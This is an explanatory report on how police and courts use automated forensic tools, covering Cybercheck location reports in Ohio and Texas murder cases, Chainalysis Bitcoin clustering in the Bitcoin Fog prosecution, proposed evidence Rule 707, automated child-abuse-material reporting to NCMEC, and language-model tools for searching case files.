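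These claims appear in WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), which drew on hundreds of pages of court filings, testimony and police records. It found prices as low as $309 a case, while NBC News saw contracts and proposals worth $11,000 to $35,000.

It is unclear how many police forces used the product. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* cites NBC News figures of nearly 8,000 cases and nearly 300 agencies by 2023. Multiple searches per case could explain why there were fewer cases than searches, but the later count of agencies should not be lower than the earlier one.

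Cybercheck's accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Mosher puts its accuracy above 90%, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association. Each report also carries its own accuracy rating, such as 93.13% in one murder case and 97.25% in another. Yet Mosher testified that only one of about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 had put somebody in the wrong place. If those searches had similar ratings, and the ratings were probabilities, between about 80 and 200 of the locations should have been wrong. Either the ratings mean something else or most of the errors went unreported or undetected.

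Cybercheck does not keep the evidence behind its reports, so nobody outside the company can work out how it reached its conclusions. Mosher testified that it does not record where its data came from, how it connected one item with another or how it calculated the accuracy rating. It also discards contrary information, such as a sign that an email address belongs to someone else. He said the company could not save everything because the system searches zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). However, saving only the few pages that supported one report would take very little space.

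### The Akron murder cases

In August 2020, two men opened fire on a family in a driveway in Akron, Ohio, and killed 20-month-old Tyree Halsell. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza. They obtained his phone's location data from Sprint and asked Google which devices had been near the scene, but found nothing that placed him there. Two years later they received a three-page Cybercheck report. According to the report, which gave an accuracy of 93.13%, Mendoza's cyber profile had made contact with two wireless devices near the address after 9 pm.

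Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that Cybercheck's first report had the wrong date. The shooting happened on 2 August, but a police employee had apparently asked about 20 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date but the same devices, time of day and accuracy rating. The company stood by both reports and told WIRED that a profile often appears at the same place on different dates. A forensics firm that examined the evidence told the court that such an exact repetition was "implausible", according to The Week.

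The typing error accidentally tested Cybercheck. If the software returns the same answer whatever date the police enter, it places guilty and innocent men at the scene equally often, so its report does not change the odds of guilt. One pair of reports can't prove that it always did this, and Mendoza could have been at the address on both evenings. But the police needed a reason to believe he was, and they had found none in the phone records.

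Malarcik also tried to examine the software. He says experts who saw the code in another case found a couple of hundred lines that searched public websites, whereas Mosher had testified that there were a million. Neither Mosher nor his company answered WIRED's questions about this. Malarcik then asked for a *Daubert* hearing, at which a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to go before a jury. Prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, dropped the report two days before the hearing. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024. His plea suggests that detectives suspected the right man, but it does not show that Cybercheck located him.

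The table gives the outcome of this and other challenges as of October 2024, when WIRED published its investigation.

| Defendant | What happened to the Cybercheck evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Prosecutors withdrew it before the hearing | Guilty plea and at least 15 years in prison |
| Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, Ohio | The defence did not challenge it | Murder convictions, which an appeals court upheld |
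| Javion Rankin, Deair Wray, Demonte Carr and Demetrius Carr, Ohio | Judges excluded it unless the defence could see the source code | Prosecutors appealed several of the rulings, and an appeals court found that excluding the reports had been an error |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Prosecutors withdrew it halfway through a hearing | Murder conviction and a life sentence |
| A man in Boulder County, Colorado | The defence investigated Mosher's record as a witness | Prosecutors dropped the charges |

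None of these courts decided whether Cybercheck works. The Ohio appeals court ruled on other grounds. The Texas hearing was the only *Daubert* hearing Cybercheck had faced, and it ended before the defence could cross-examine Mosher. At Black's trial, Mosher told the jury that only one search in 2,900 had been wrong, and the defence did not challenge the use of his product. Summit County prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck reports from three more murder cases after Mendoza's, so a defendant's chance of facing this evidence depended a good deal on whether his lawyer objected to it.

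The Colorado case depended on Mosher's own credibility. He had told the court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. According to WIRED, Canadian prosecutors said that he had not testified in one of them, in which the defendant was a relative of his who had pleaded guilty. They said that nobody had ever been charged in the other. The company attributed this to a misunderstanding. So did Brian Stano, a prosecutor, according to a transcript that NBC News obtained. In October 2024 the Summit County sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

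In several of these cases, police already had a suspect when they turned to Cybercheck. Texas deputies had found threatening messages from Cerna to the victim, his former girlfriend, but could not place him near the field where her body lay. The Cybercheck report listed a contact between his profile and a nearby wireless printer. New York State Police cited a Cybercheck report when they charged Edward Holley in 2023 with a murder committed 20 years earlier. Holley had long been a suspect, as Gomez reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (2024). Because each report supplied evidence that detectives had been unable to find, they should have checked it with particular care.

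Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the Summit County prosecutor, defended the reports by saying that in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck's findings had matched what detectives found themselves. That would be good evidence if the company had known nothing about the detectives' findings. But in Mendoza's case, the police had asked whether the system could place him at a particular address on a particular day, so a report placing him there would match their theory even if it was worthless.

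### How police could have tested the reports

Mosher testified that a skilled investigator given a Cybercheck report would reach "the exact same results" from public sources. Police could have tested this claim by asking an investigator to try. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, reviewed Cybercheck reports for WIRED with colleagues and thought it highly unlikely that all the information was public. To find out when a phone contacted a wireless network, an investigator must intercept the signal or obtain records from the phone or the network, none of which is open to the public. The company behind Cybercheck said only that there was no single source for such contacts.

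Investigators can also check parts of a report without knowing the method. When Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a warrant for an email account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, the provider replied that the account had never existed. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where a suspect's profile had supposedly contacted a router. The resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router with the reported name. In a Texas case, nobody could find the printer mentioned in the report.

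A false email address makes the location much less credible, because the system is supposed to locate people through such identifiers, but it does not prove the location wrong. Finding that the router existed would have been less informative, because police would still not have known whether the suspect's phone had ever connected to it. Records of connections often disappear within months, and Cybercheck reports could concern events many years old.

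A better check would have tested the product on questions to which the police knew the answers. A force could have asked 20 officers for permission to submit their details, with the right address for half of them and a place they had never visited for the other half. The false addresses are essential because a system that placed every officer at the submitted address would get a perfect score on the true ones. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, but a few confident sightings of officers in places they had never been would have been enough to show that the product was unreliable. Such a test requires no access to the code and follows the same principle as the black-box studies of fingerprint examiners.

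WIRED found little sign that police asked for any such evidence before they bought the product. The company offered to run cases for free, and agencies recommended it to one another. Gessner's office asked the Ohio bureau's cybercrime unit for its opinion, and the unit said the technology made sense. In its own $30,000 trial, the bureau submitted more than a dozen cases and received no results on many of them. It found some of the leads it did receive useless and decided not to renew the contract.

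Some leads may have been good, but police could not always act on them without supporting evidence. Aurora police called Cybercheck "beneficial" in two of five cases, although neither had led to an arrest. In Illinois, a report placed a mother in Oregon with the daughter she had allegedly abducted. Sergeant Dan Eichholz could not get a search warrant because the report gave no supporting evidence. A shop worker in North Carolina recognised the mother in 2023, and Eichholz then learned that the two had indeed lived in Oregon until a few months earlier.

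### How Bitcoin tracing groups addresses

Bitcoin tracing starts with the blockchain, a downloadable public record of every payment. It shows the amounts and addresses but not the people behind them. A judge quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* described such payments as "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public". Investigators use tracing software to try to group addresses that have the same owner and then to identify that owner, a step known as attribution.

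Suppose Anna has 0.6 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and she wants to pay a dealer 1 bitcoin. Her wallet program combines the two amounts, sends 1 bitcoin to the dealer and returns the remaining 0.1 (leaving aside the transaction fee) to a new address, C, as change. Spending from an address requires its private key, a kind of password, so whoever made this payment had the keys to both A and B. The software therefore works on the presumption that A and B have one owner. This is called the co-spend rule, and it is the oldest and most common way to group addresses into what analysts call a cluster.

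The payment also has two recipients, the dealer's address and C. If the software can tell which of them received the change, it can add C to Anna's cluster. If Anna later spends from C together with a fourth address, E, the software can add E too. If E once received money from an exchange that holds a copy of her passport, police can ask the exchange for her name and so identify the owner of all four addresses.

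The co-spend rule fails when several people build a payment together. In a CoinJoin, Anna, Ben and Carla might each contribute 1 bitcoin from their own address and receive 1 bitcoin at a new one. Each signs only for their own contribution, so nobody shares a key, and an outsider can't tell whose money went where. The rule would still treat all three as one person, so if Ben is a drug dealer, Anna's address would be placed in his cluster.

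If Anna's cluster has 500 addresses and Ben's has 2,000, one wrong link puts all 2,500 under a single name. When wrong links keep merging clusters, specialists call the result cluster collapse. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, wrote that nobody had rigorously evaluated the rules then in use. They collected payments where they knew which address had received the change, used them to test rules for identifying that address, and developed ways to detect and prevent collapse.

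Reactor uses other rules in addition to co-spending, and they differ in how much an outsider can check.

| Type of rule | Basis for the link | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Co-spend | Two addresses funded the same payment | The payment itself, on the public blockchain |
| Behavioural | Payments share habits typical of a particular service's software | The payments, but the full rule only with the company's help |
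| Intelligence-based | Information from outside the blockchain, such as a seized server or a court file | Only the source, if the company or the police disclose it |

An outsider who checks a co-spend link by hand can confirm that the software read the blockchain correctly, but not that one person controlled both addresses, because the check relies on the software's presumption that addresses used together to fund a payment have the same owner. Somebody also has to consider whether the payment could have been a joint one and look for corroboration, such as the exchange's customer records.

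### The case against Roman Sterlingov

Reactor's most important test in court was the case of Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national whom US authorities arrested at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. They accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, or service that pools customers' coins and pays out different ones to hide where the money came from. The journalists L33tz and Baydakova reported that, according to the government, Bitcoin Fog handled nearly $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million connected with darknet markets.

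Two prosecution experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, used Reactor to work out which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. The defence called the software "junk science". Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, argued that Chainalysis could not state its error rate or point to peer-reviewed research on its accuracy, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*. The defence also submitted a 41-page report by Jonelle Still of CipherTrace. She called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees tracing companies, Fortune (2024) reported. Still knew the field well, but she also worked for another tracing company.

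Chainalysis also resisted requests for its source code. When the defence put forward an expert to examine it, the company filed a response in September 2023 with a proposed protective order that would set conditions for seeing the code (Chainalysis, 2023). The defence and its experts did receive an account of the behavioural rules in Bisbee's report, but the government wanted to keep the finer details confidential. These included the "kickouts", or behaviour that would make Chainalysis leave an address out of a cluster. The government argued that criminals could use these details to avoid detection, according to court text on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. That is a real danger, but it doesn't justify keeping the rules from a defence expert who is under a court order restricting their disclosure.

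Judge Randolph Moss held a series of *Daubert* hearings and admitted the analysis in February 2024. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) gives a lawyers' account of the ruling. The judge reasoned in part that Reactor mostly saves time, because much of the work could be done by hand, and that anyone with the public data and enough time could confirm or dispute a particular cluster. The argument is strong for co-spending but weaker for the other rules, since what Chainalysis knows about a service from other sources is not on the blockchain.

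The clusters alone could not show that Sterlingov ran the mixer. He admitted using Bitcoin Fog, and a customer would also have received money from it. Prosecutors told the jury that he had paid for its domain name and appeared to have tested the service with small transactions before it opened. They also used exchange records to argue that he had earned millions of dollars in commissions. Sterlingov replied that he had set up the domain for a client as a freelancer, according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin Fog coin mixer operator Roman Sterlingov found guilty in jury trial*.

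The odds formula from the section on line-ups, applied here to invented numbers, shows why this other evidence mattered. If an operator and a regular customer are both 90% likely to have received a payment from the mixer, such a payment does not change the odds that Sterlingov was the operator rather than a customer. If an operator is 50% likely to have left traces of early tests and a customer 1% likely, those traces multiply the odds by 50. But by Sterlingov's account, he was a contractor who might have tested the service for his client. If such a contractor is 10% likely to have left similar traces, they multiply the odds that he was the operator rather than a contractor by only 5. The jury had to weigh the rest of the evidence to choose between the two stories.

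In March 2024 the jury found him guilty on all counts, according to the US Department of Justice. The court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. The federal appeals court in Washington heard his appeal in May 2026 and upheld the conviction on 25 September. It found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough, as Keely reported in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (2026).

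### Tests against seized records

The best independent evidence on Reactor's accuracy was published in 2025, so the judge in 2024 did not have it. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with records police had seized from three criminal services: the mixer BestMixer and two darknet markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. The records showed which addresses belonged to each service, so the researchers could count both the addresses Chainalysis had wrongly attributed to a service and those it had missed.

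Chainalysis had correctly attributed between 24.54% and 94.85% of a service's addresses, depending on the service, and fewer than 0.5% of its attributions were false positives. An address in one of these clusters therefore almost certainly belonged there, but the cluster might omit other addresses the service used, so estimates of how much money a service handled are likely to be too low. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changed over time and that adding a second tracing company's data made it harder to generalise from the results.

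An error rate below 0.5% could still mean up to 50 wrong addresses in a cluster of 10,000. These errors would probably occur in groups, because one mistaken link can add all of an innocent person's addresses at once. A low average error rate is therefore less reassuring about a defendant connected to the cluster by one unusual payment than about the cluster as a whole.

Critics who had contributed to a court brief against the reliability of these tools object that the company may have already known too much about the services in the test. Police had seized all three services years earlier, and the company might have used information from those seizures to build or correct its clusters. If so, the test would be weaker evidence of how the software performs on unfamiliar data. The critics' article, republished by MEXC as *Hazy Transparency* (2026), describes a preliminary test on such data.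 They took transactions from ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, and rewrote them as joint Bitcoin payments. For example, ten deposits followed by ten withdrawals became one payment with ten contributors and ten recipients. They then applied the co-spend rule.

In every pool, the co-spending rule wrongly included at least 7% of outside addresses and missed at least 18% of the mixer's own. In four pools, both rates exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance. But the critics deliberately chose data that violate the rule's main assumption, and they acknowledge that the test was "brutal". They also tested the basic rule without the exceptions that Chainalysis says it applies. The result confirms that co-spending fails on joint payments, which specialists already knew, but gives little indication of how often Reactor makes that mistake.

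More usefully, they point out that an investigator who comes across a new service may not know whether the rule works on it. The obvious remedy is to record the software's clusters when an investigation starts and compare them with the service's own records if police later seize those records. Chainalysis could not then have used the seized records to form its clusters. Police and the company could run this test on every future seizure with little effort, and publish the failures along with the successes.

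### What judges ask about software

Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges assessing scientific evidence consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists generally accept it. A method does not have to satisfy every one of these criteria. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 also requires the expert to have enough data and to have applied the method reliably in the case at hand.

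Reactor's record on these questions was mixed in 2024. The co-spend rule was public and researchers had studied it for a decade, but the defence could fairly complain that nobody had measured the product's own error rate. The judge could still admit the analysis because the defence had the same blockchain as the prosecution and could look for wrong clusters. Cybercheck had no published method, independent test or credible error rate, and it left the defence no data to examine. Lisa Borden, a Texas prosecutor, said she had withdrawn the report on Cerna because her office would have needed to authenticate the data.

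Access to source code would have helped less than one might expect from the arguments over it. It might have shown whether Cybercheck contained the algorithms Mosher described, which is presumably why the Ohio judges demanded it. But even perfect code cannot show whether Mendoza's phone was near a router in 2020 if nobody kept the data that the code processed. With Reactor, the defence could test many of the links without the code. For most disputes about a particular lead, the underlying records and a test on known cases are more useful than the source code.

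Court hearings on the software also come late. Police had already used Cybercheck reports to help charge people before any judge examined the product, and rules on expert evidence do not normally apply when police seek an arrest warrant. As its critics argue in the MEXC article, the co-spending rule may justify asking an exchange for customer records and still be too weak to convict somebody.

### Proposed Rule 707

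The federal judiciary has considered a new rule, proposed Rule 707, for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would apply to the same testimony from a person, the judge would have to find that the machine's output met that rule's reliability standards. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* includes the text of the proposal, which exempts basic scientific instruments. The rule is meant to stop lawyers from avoiding questions about a program by presenting its output without a witness to cross-examine.

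The judiciary's Standing Committee on rules approved the draft for public comment in June 2025. The draft drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule was too broad. Others called it premature or feared that it would cause long side disputes about software.

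The advisory committee reviewed the draft on 7 May 2026 and decided not to advance it, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). In June the Standing Committee sent it back for revision and further study. The advisory committee scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the proposal could not take effect for more than three years, even if it survives.

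Rule 707 would probably have changed little in the cases described here. Scholl and Bisbee testified as experts, so Rule 702 already covered their use of Reactor. Mosher also testified about Cybercheck, and those trials took place in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. Rule 707 would matter more if a federal prosecutor offered a report like Mendoza's with no witness from the company. Defence lawyers would still have to find out that police had used the software and ask for a hearing, which Black's and Mahdi's lawyers did not do even though Mosher testified.

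## Automated reports of child sexual abuse material

Police receive reports of child sexual abuse material without requesting them, unlike Cybercheck reports, which they had to order. American law requires online companies to report such images and videos once they know about them, and companies use software for much of the searching. A nonprofit organisation, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs the reporting system, the CyberTipline. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Police cannot investigate anywhere near that many, so they may not get to a correct lead in time for it to be useful.

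### From a platform to a police unit

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Stanford Internet Observatory, traces the route a report takes. A company's software scans what users upload and flags some of the files. An employee may look at a flagged file, or the system may send a report automatically. The report form has fields for the user's details, the time of the incident and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. It also has boxes to tick if an employee has viewed the file or if the file is probably a meme.

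NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to police there. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads from outside the United States. Many American reports go to one of 61 regional task forces, which investigate them, pass them to a local police department or close them. A detective usually needs a subpoena to match an IP address to a subscriber and a warrant to obtain the contents of the user's account.

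NCMEC's staff also label files with details such as the child's approximate age, and software then recognises the same files when they come in again. This saves a great deal of work, because fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports in 2025, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

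### Known files and new ones

Companies find known material by comparing hashes. A hash is a code that a program calculates from a file, so a company can check uploads against a list of codes without storing the abuse images. With an exact hash, any change to the file produces a different code, so a match is almost certainly right, but a resized copy will not match. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks, so an altered copy gets a similar code. The program reports a match when two codes are close enough, which occasionally happens with unrelated pictures. Some programs let the company choose how close the codes must be, much as a police force chooses the threshold for a face search.

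Even a correct match shows only that somebody once judged the original file illegal. NCMEC says its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Other lists seem less reliable, since some of the people Grossman and colleagues interviewed said that a match against those lists may not indicate abuse at all.

Hashes can only find pictures that have already been identified. To find new ones, companies use classifiers, programs that assess an image by its resemblance to the examples they were trained on. New images are often more urgent because the abuse may still be going on. But a classifier has to distinguish children from adults and sexual pictures from innocent ones, and it can easily misclassify a 22-year-old who looks 17 or a baby in the bath. One company admitted to Grossman and colleagues that it had automatically reported many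 files that its AI tool had wrongly classified as abuse. It investigated only after learning that NCMEC would publicly list it as a source of unusable reports.

Newer tools are used for even harder judgements. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) says the company now uses language models to find advertisements that look harmless but seem to direct people to illegal material elsewhere. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before any user complained, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta deploys new AI tools to tackle child sexual exploitation on Facebook*. That percentage does not measure how often the software was right.

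Companies also have good reason to report doubtful files. At the time of the Stanford study, a company could be fined $300,000 for failing to report illegal material but lost very little by making a mistaken report.

### Why the totals rise and fall

The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014, 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, cites NCMEC's warning that the drop in 2024 did not mean less harm, partly because companies could now bundle reports of the same viral content.

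Encryption also reduced the number of reports, since a company cannot scan messages it cannot read. NCMEC says encryption contributed to a 19% fall in reports in 2024, according to América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes*. The drop from 36.2 million to 20.5 million is 43%, so the 19% figure presumably counts bundled incidents separately.

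Changes in the law can increase the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children as well as abuse images. Companies' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking itself is very unlikely to have increased twelvefold in two years.

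The totals also depend on how hard each company looks for the material. Meta's platforms sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of the total, and Apple sent 296. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is.

### How many reports police can use

Published figures on useful reports measure different things. The German figures in the table come from the country's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The others are taken or calculated from Grossman and colleagues.

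| Reports | Share | What the share means |
|---|---|---|
| All CyberTipline reports, 2022 | 49% | The report had enough information for police, and the image was not a viral one that many people had already reported |
| 908,762 reports to US task forces, 2023 | 74% | NCMEC considered the report actionable |
| 205,728 reports to Germany, 2024 | 52% | The content was relevant under German criminal law |
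| About 15,000 reports to Belgium, 2021 | 40% | The content broke Belgian law |

A report can fail the American test even when the software is right. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports in 2025 after it detected possible abuse images in data for training AI models. None contained usable information about an offender or a victim, presumably because the files came from large collections of data rather than a customer's account. Police therefore had nobody to investigate, even though many of the images may well have been illegal.

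Reports can also fail the German or Belgian test without a technical error, for example because the age of consent there is lower than in the United States. Police can learn little about urgency from either test. A viral video, for instance, may be plainly illegal but give police no information about the person who made it.

In 2025, NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, which usually have enough information for police to act, and 4.5 million as informational. These add up to more than the number of reports it received that year, so dividing either by the total could give a misleading share.

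In Germany, BKA staff first decide whether a report is criminally relevant, then look for a starting point for an investigation and the local force responsible. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president told reporters that the office passed on only about 16,000 cases in 2024 and that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect. Several reports about the same person may therefore explain part of the gap between the 106,353 relevant reports and the 16,000 cases.

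Generative AI adds to the work. Excluding Amazon's submissions, NCMEC sorted about 330,000 AI-related reports from 2025 by type. In about 145,000, users had altered abuse images with AI tools, and another 133,000 contained too little information to tell how anyone had used the technology. Some gaps in reporting are easy to fix. In 2025, more than half of the reports from Amazon, the dating app Grindr and the AI company X.AI lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, but these companies' reports improved significantly in early 2026.

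### Two reports that look the same

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, 13 police officers, 12 people from civil society groups and eight NCMEC staff. They also spoke to federal officials, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. All but one of the American officers specialised in crimes against children, so the study may understate the difficulties less experienced officers face.

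Officers told researchers that two reports, each of a single uploaded image, could look almost identical even though only one might lead to a person who was abusing a child. The researchers cite one such report that led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer said that many of his unit's big cases had started with single-file reports that had the lowest priority rating.

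Another officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. These figures don't measure how many children police would have found by investigating the remaining reports.

To find out, a task force could fully investigate a random sample of the reports it would otherwise close. If 200 investigations found three children in danger, the true rate among such reports would probably be between about 0.3% and 4%, which is imprecise but better than a guess. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recommends that NCMEC and the task forces work with researchers to study how reports relate to arrests and the identification of victims.

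Better reports would help too. Police most need details of the offender and the victim, the file itself, any accompanying chat and the exact time. They also need the IP address from which the user uploaded the file. One company at first supplied only login addresses, which are less useful because the user may have logged in from somewhere else. If a report omits the time zone, police may identify the wrong customer, since an internet provider may have assigned the same address to someone else a few hours later.

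The surrounding chat can change what an image means. An investigator outside the United States gave the example of someone who threatens a rival sports team and then sends an image of what they threatened to do. The image may be illegal, but it is far less worrying than the same image sent after a threat to a child.

Companies disagree about whether to include their suspicions in their reports. One officer wanted a platform to say when it suspected an account had been hacked, so he could give the report a lower priority. Some employees feared that a wrong guess would damage a prosecution. Another platform includes its suspicions but tells police to verify them, which officers find very helpful. This seems the best approach, provided officers do verify them.

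### A queue with fixed hours

A detective on a task force may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. If the detective works 1,760 hours, that leaves 53 minutes for each report, including time for any subpoenas and warrants.

Suppose a unit can examine 40 reports a day and receives exactly 40, two of which are urgent. A company then introduces a detection tool that sends the unit another 40 low-value reports every day. The unit still examines 40, so its backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 1,200 after 30 working days. If staff take reports in order of arrival, a new urgent report will then wait 30 working days, although the number of urgent reports arriving each day has not changed.

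The unit could instead use software to flag reports that seem urgent, then examine those first. The table compares two hypothetical ranking systems with using no ranking.

| Method | Urgent reports flagged | Other reports flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | None | None | Not applicable | 30 working days |
| Good ranking | 90% | 20% | Same day | 53 working days |
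| Poor ranking | 70% | 60% | 6 working days | Never reached |

The good system flags about 17 reports a day, which staff can easily handle. The poor one flags about 48, more than they can examine, so a backlog forms even among the flagged reports. Under both systems, the urgent reports that are missed wait longer than they would with no ranking. A unit that ranks its reports should therefore also examine some of the unflagged ones at random.

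Delay can also destroy evidence. At the time of Grossman and colleagues' study, companies had to preserve reported material for only 90 days. If the invented unit kept working in order of arrival, a report that came in after 13 weeks would wait another 13 weeks, or 91 days. By then the company might have deleted the account data that police needed to identify the user.

In one Seattle case, police did not arrest a foster parent who was abusing children until six months after a task force received a report. Neither of the two police agencies involved had told child protective services. The agencies and the state settled the resulting lawsuit for $10.5 million. Some departments have since left the task force network, and officers say fear of similar lawsuits is one reason. Leaving may protect a department, but it means fewer people are available to examine the reports.

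### Opening a file that nobody has viewed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If the law forced companies to scan their users' files, courts could treat them as government agents and exclude the evidence. US law therefore requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it. The same concern makes NCMEC reluctant to publish advice on completing its form, because defence lawyers could argue that it was directing the companies.

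Police may repeat a private search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. If a company's employee opened a picture before reporting it, an officer can open it too. Courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open pictures that only software has examined.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was a government body or agent and had needed a warrant to open a user's email and its attachments. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court required police to get a warrant for files that nobody at the company had opened. But in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), two other appeals courts had allowed officers to open such files without a warrant if their hashes matched those of files that company staff had viewed and confirmed as abuse.

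The dispute is about whether a hash match is equivalent to an employee viewing the file. If the reported file is identical to one that an employee has reviewed, the employee has in effect already seen the picture. But an officer who opens the file learns what it shows, which the company knows only from its earlier review of another copy. The argument for opening the file is stronger with an exact hash than with a perceptual hash, which can match a different picture. The argument does not apply to a new image that a classifier has flagged, because no employee has seen any copy.

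The rulings have changed practice nationwide. NCMEC no longer opens a file unless the company has marked it as viewed or publicly available, so it cannot filter out unmarked memes or pictures of adults before police receive the report. One officer estimated that about half of the reports in his system were marked this way. Some federal investigators get a warrant even for marked files, because a few companies seem to mark a file as viewed when an employee has seen the same image only in an earlier case.

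Nobody Grossman and colleagues interviewed had heard of a judge refusing a warrant to open reported files. Some task forces apply for hundreds of warrants at once. A judge can hardly examine each report closely, so the warrant may delay investigators more than it protects users. Having an employee review the files before the report goes out would avoid much of this delay and could catch obvious mistakes. But it would require more people to look at pictures of child abuse, which can traumatise them.

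### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

Review by an employee does not always catch a mistake. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them. The photographs were new, so hashing could not have matched them to a known file.

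A Google reviewer looked at the pictures and did not recognise their medical purpose. The company closed the father's account and reported him to NCMEC, which passed the report on. He appealed and explained that the pictures were for a doctor, but Google refused to restore the account. A San Francisco police investigator obtained a warrant for his Google data and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him by phone or email because he had lost both when Google closed the account. He told Google that police had cleared him, but the company still refused to restore it.

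The police check worked because the investigator considered what the father had been doing as well as what the pictures showed. That protected him from prosecution, but only after police had searched a large part of his private life. The appeal to Google was a chance to correct the mistake with much less effort and intrusion, since a message from the clinic could have confirmed his explanation.

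## AI that searches police records and drafts intelligence

The San Francisco investigator had only one man's account to search, but a large inquiry can bring in the contents of dozens of phones as well as bank records, statements and months of CCTV, and nobody may read all of it. Sean Case, the police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, told his local assembly that detectives on some cases listen to over 1,000 hours of jail calls in search of a name or a threat, according to Hindustan Times' *Good bot, bad bot*. His department has adopted a program, made by the start-up Closure, that searches such recordings and old case files.

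Many newer tools use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists possible police uses, from translating interviews and sorting intelligence to writing witness statements and summarising evidence for charging decisions. A summary or statement is riskier than a list of candidates in one respect, because once it is in the file, the next reader may take it for a record of what somebody saw or said.

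### How a language model answers questions about a case file

A big case file is too long for a language model to process at once, so the software usually searches it first. It splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as a face search turns a photograph into a template. It also turns the detective's question into numbers and ranks the passages by how close their meaning is to the question's. The model then uses the top few passages to write an answer, often with citations to the documents. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

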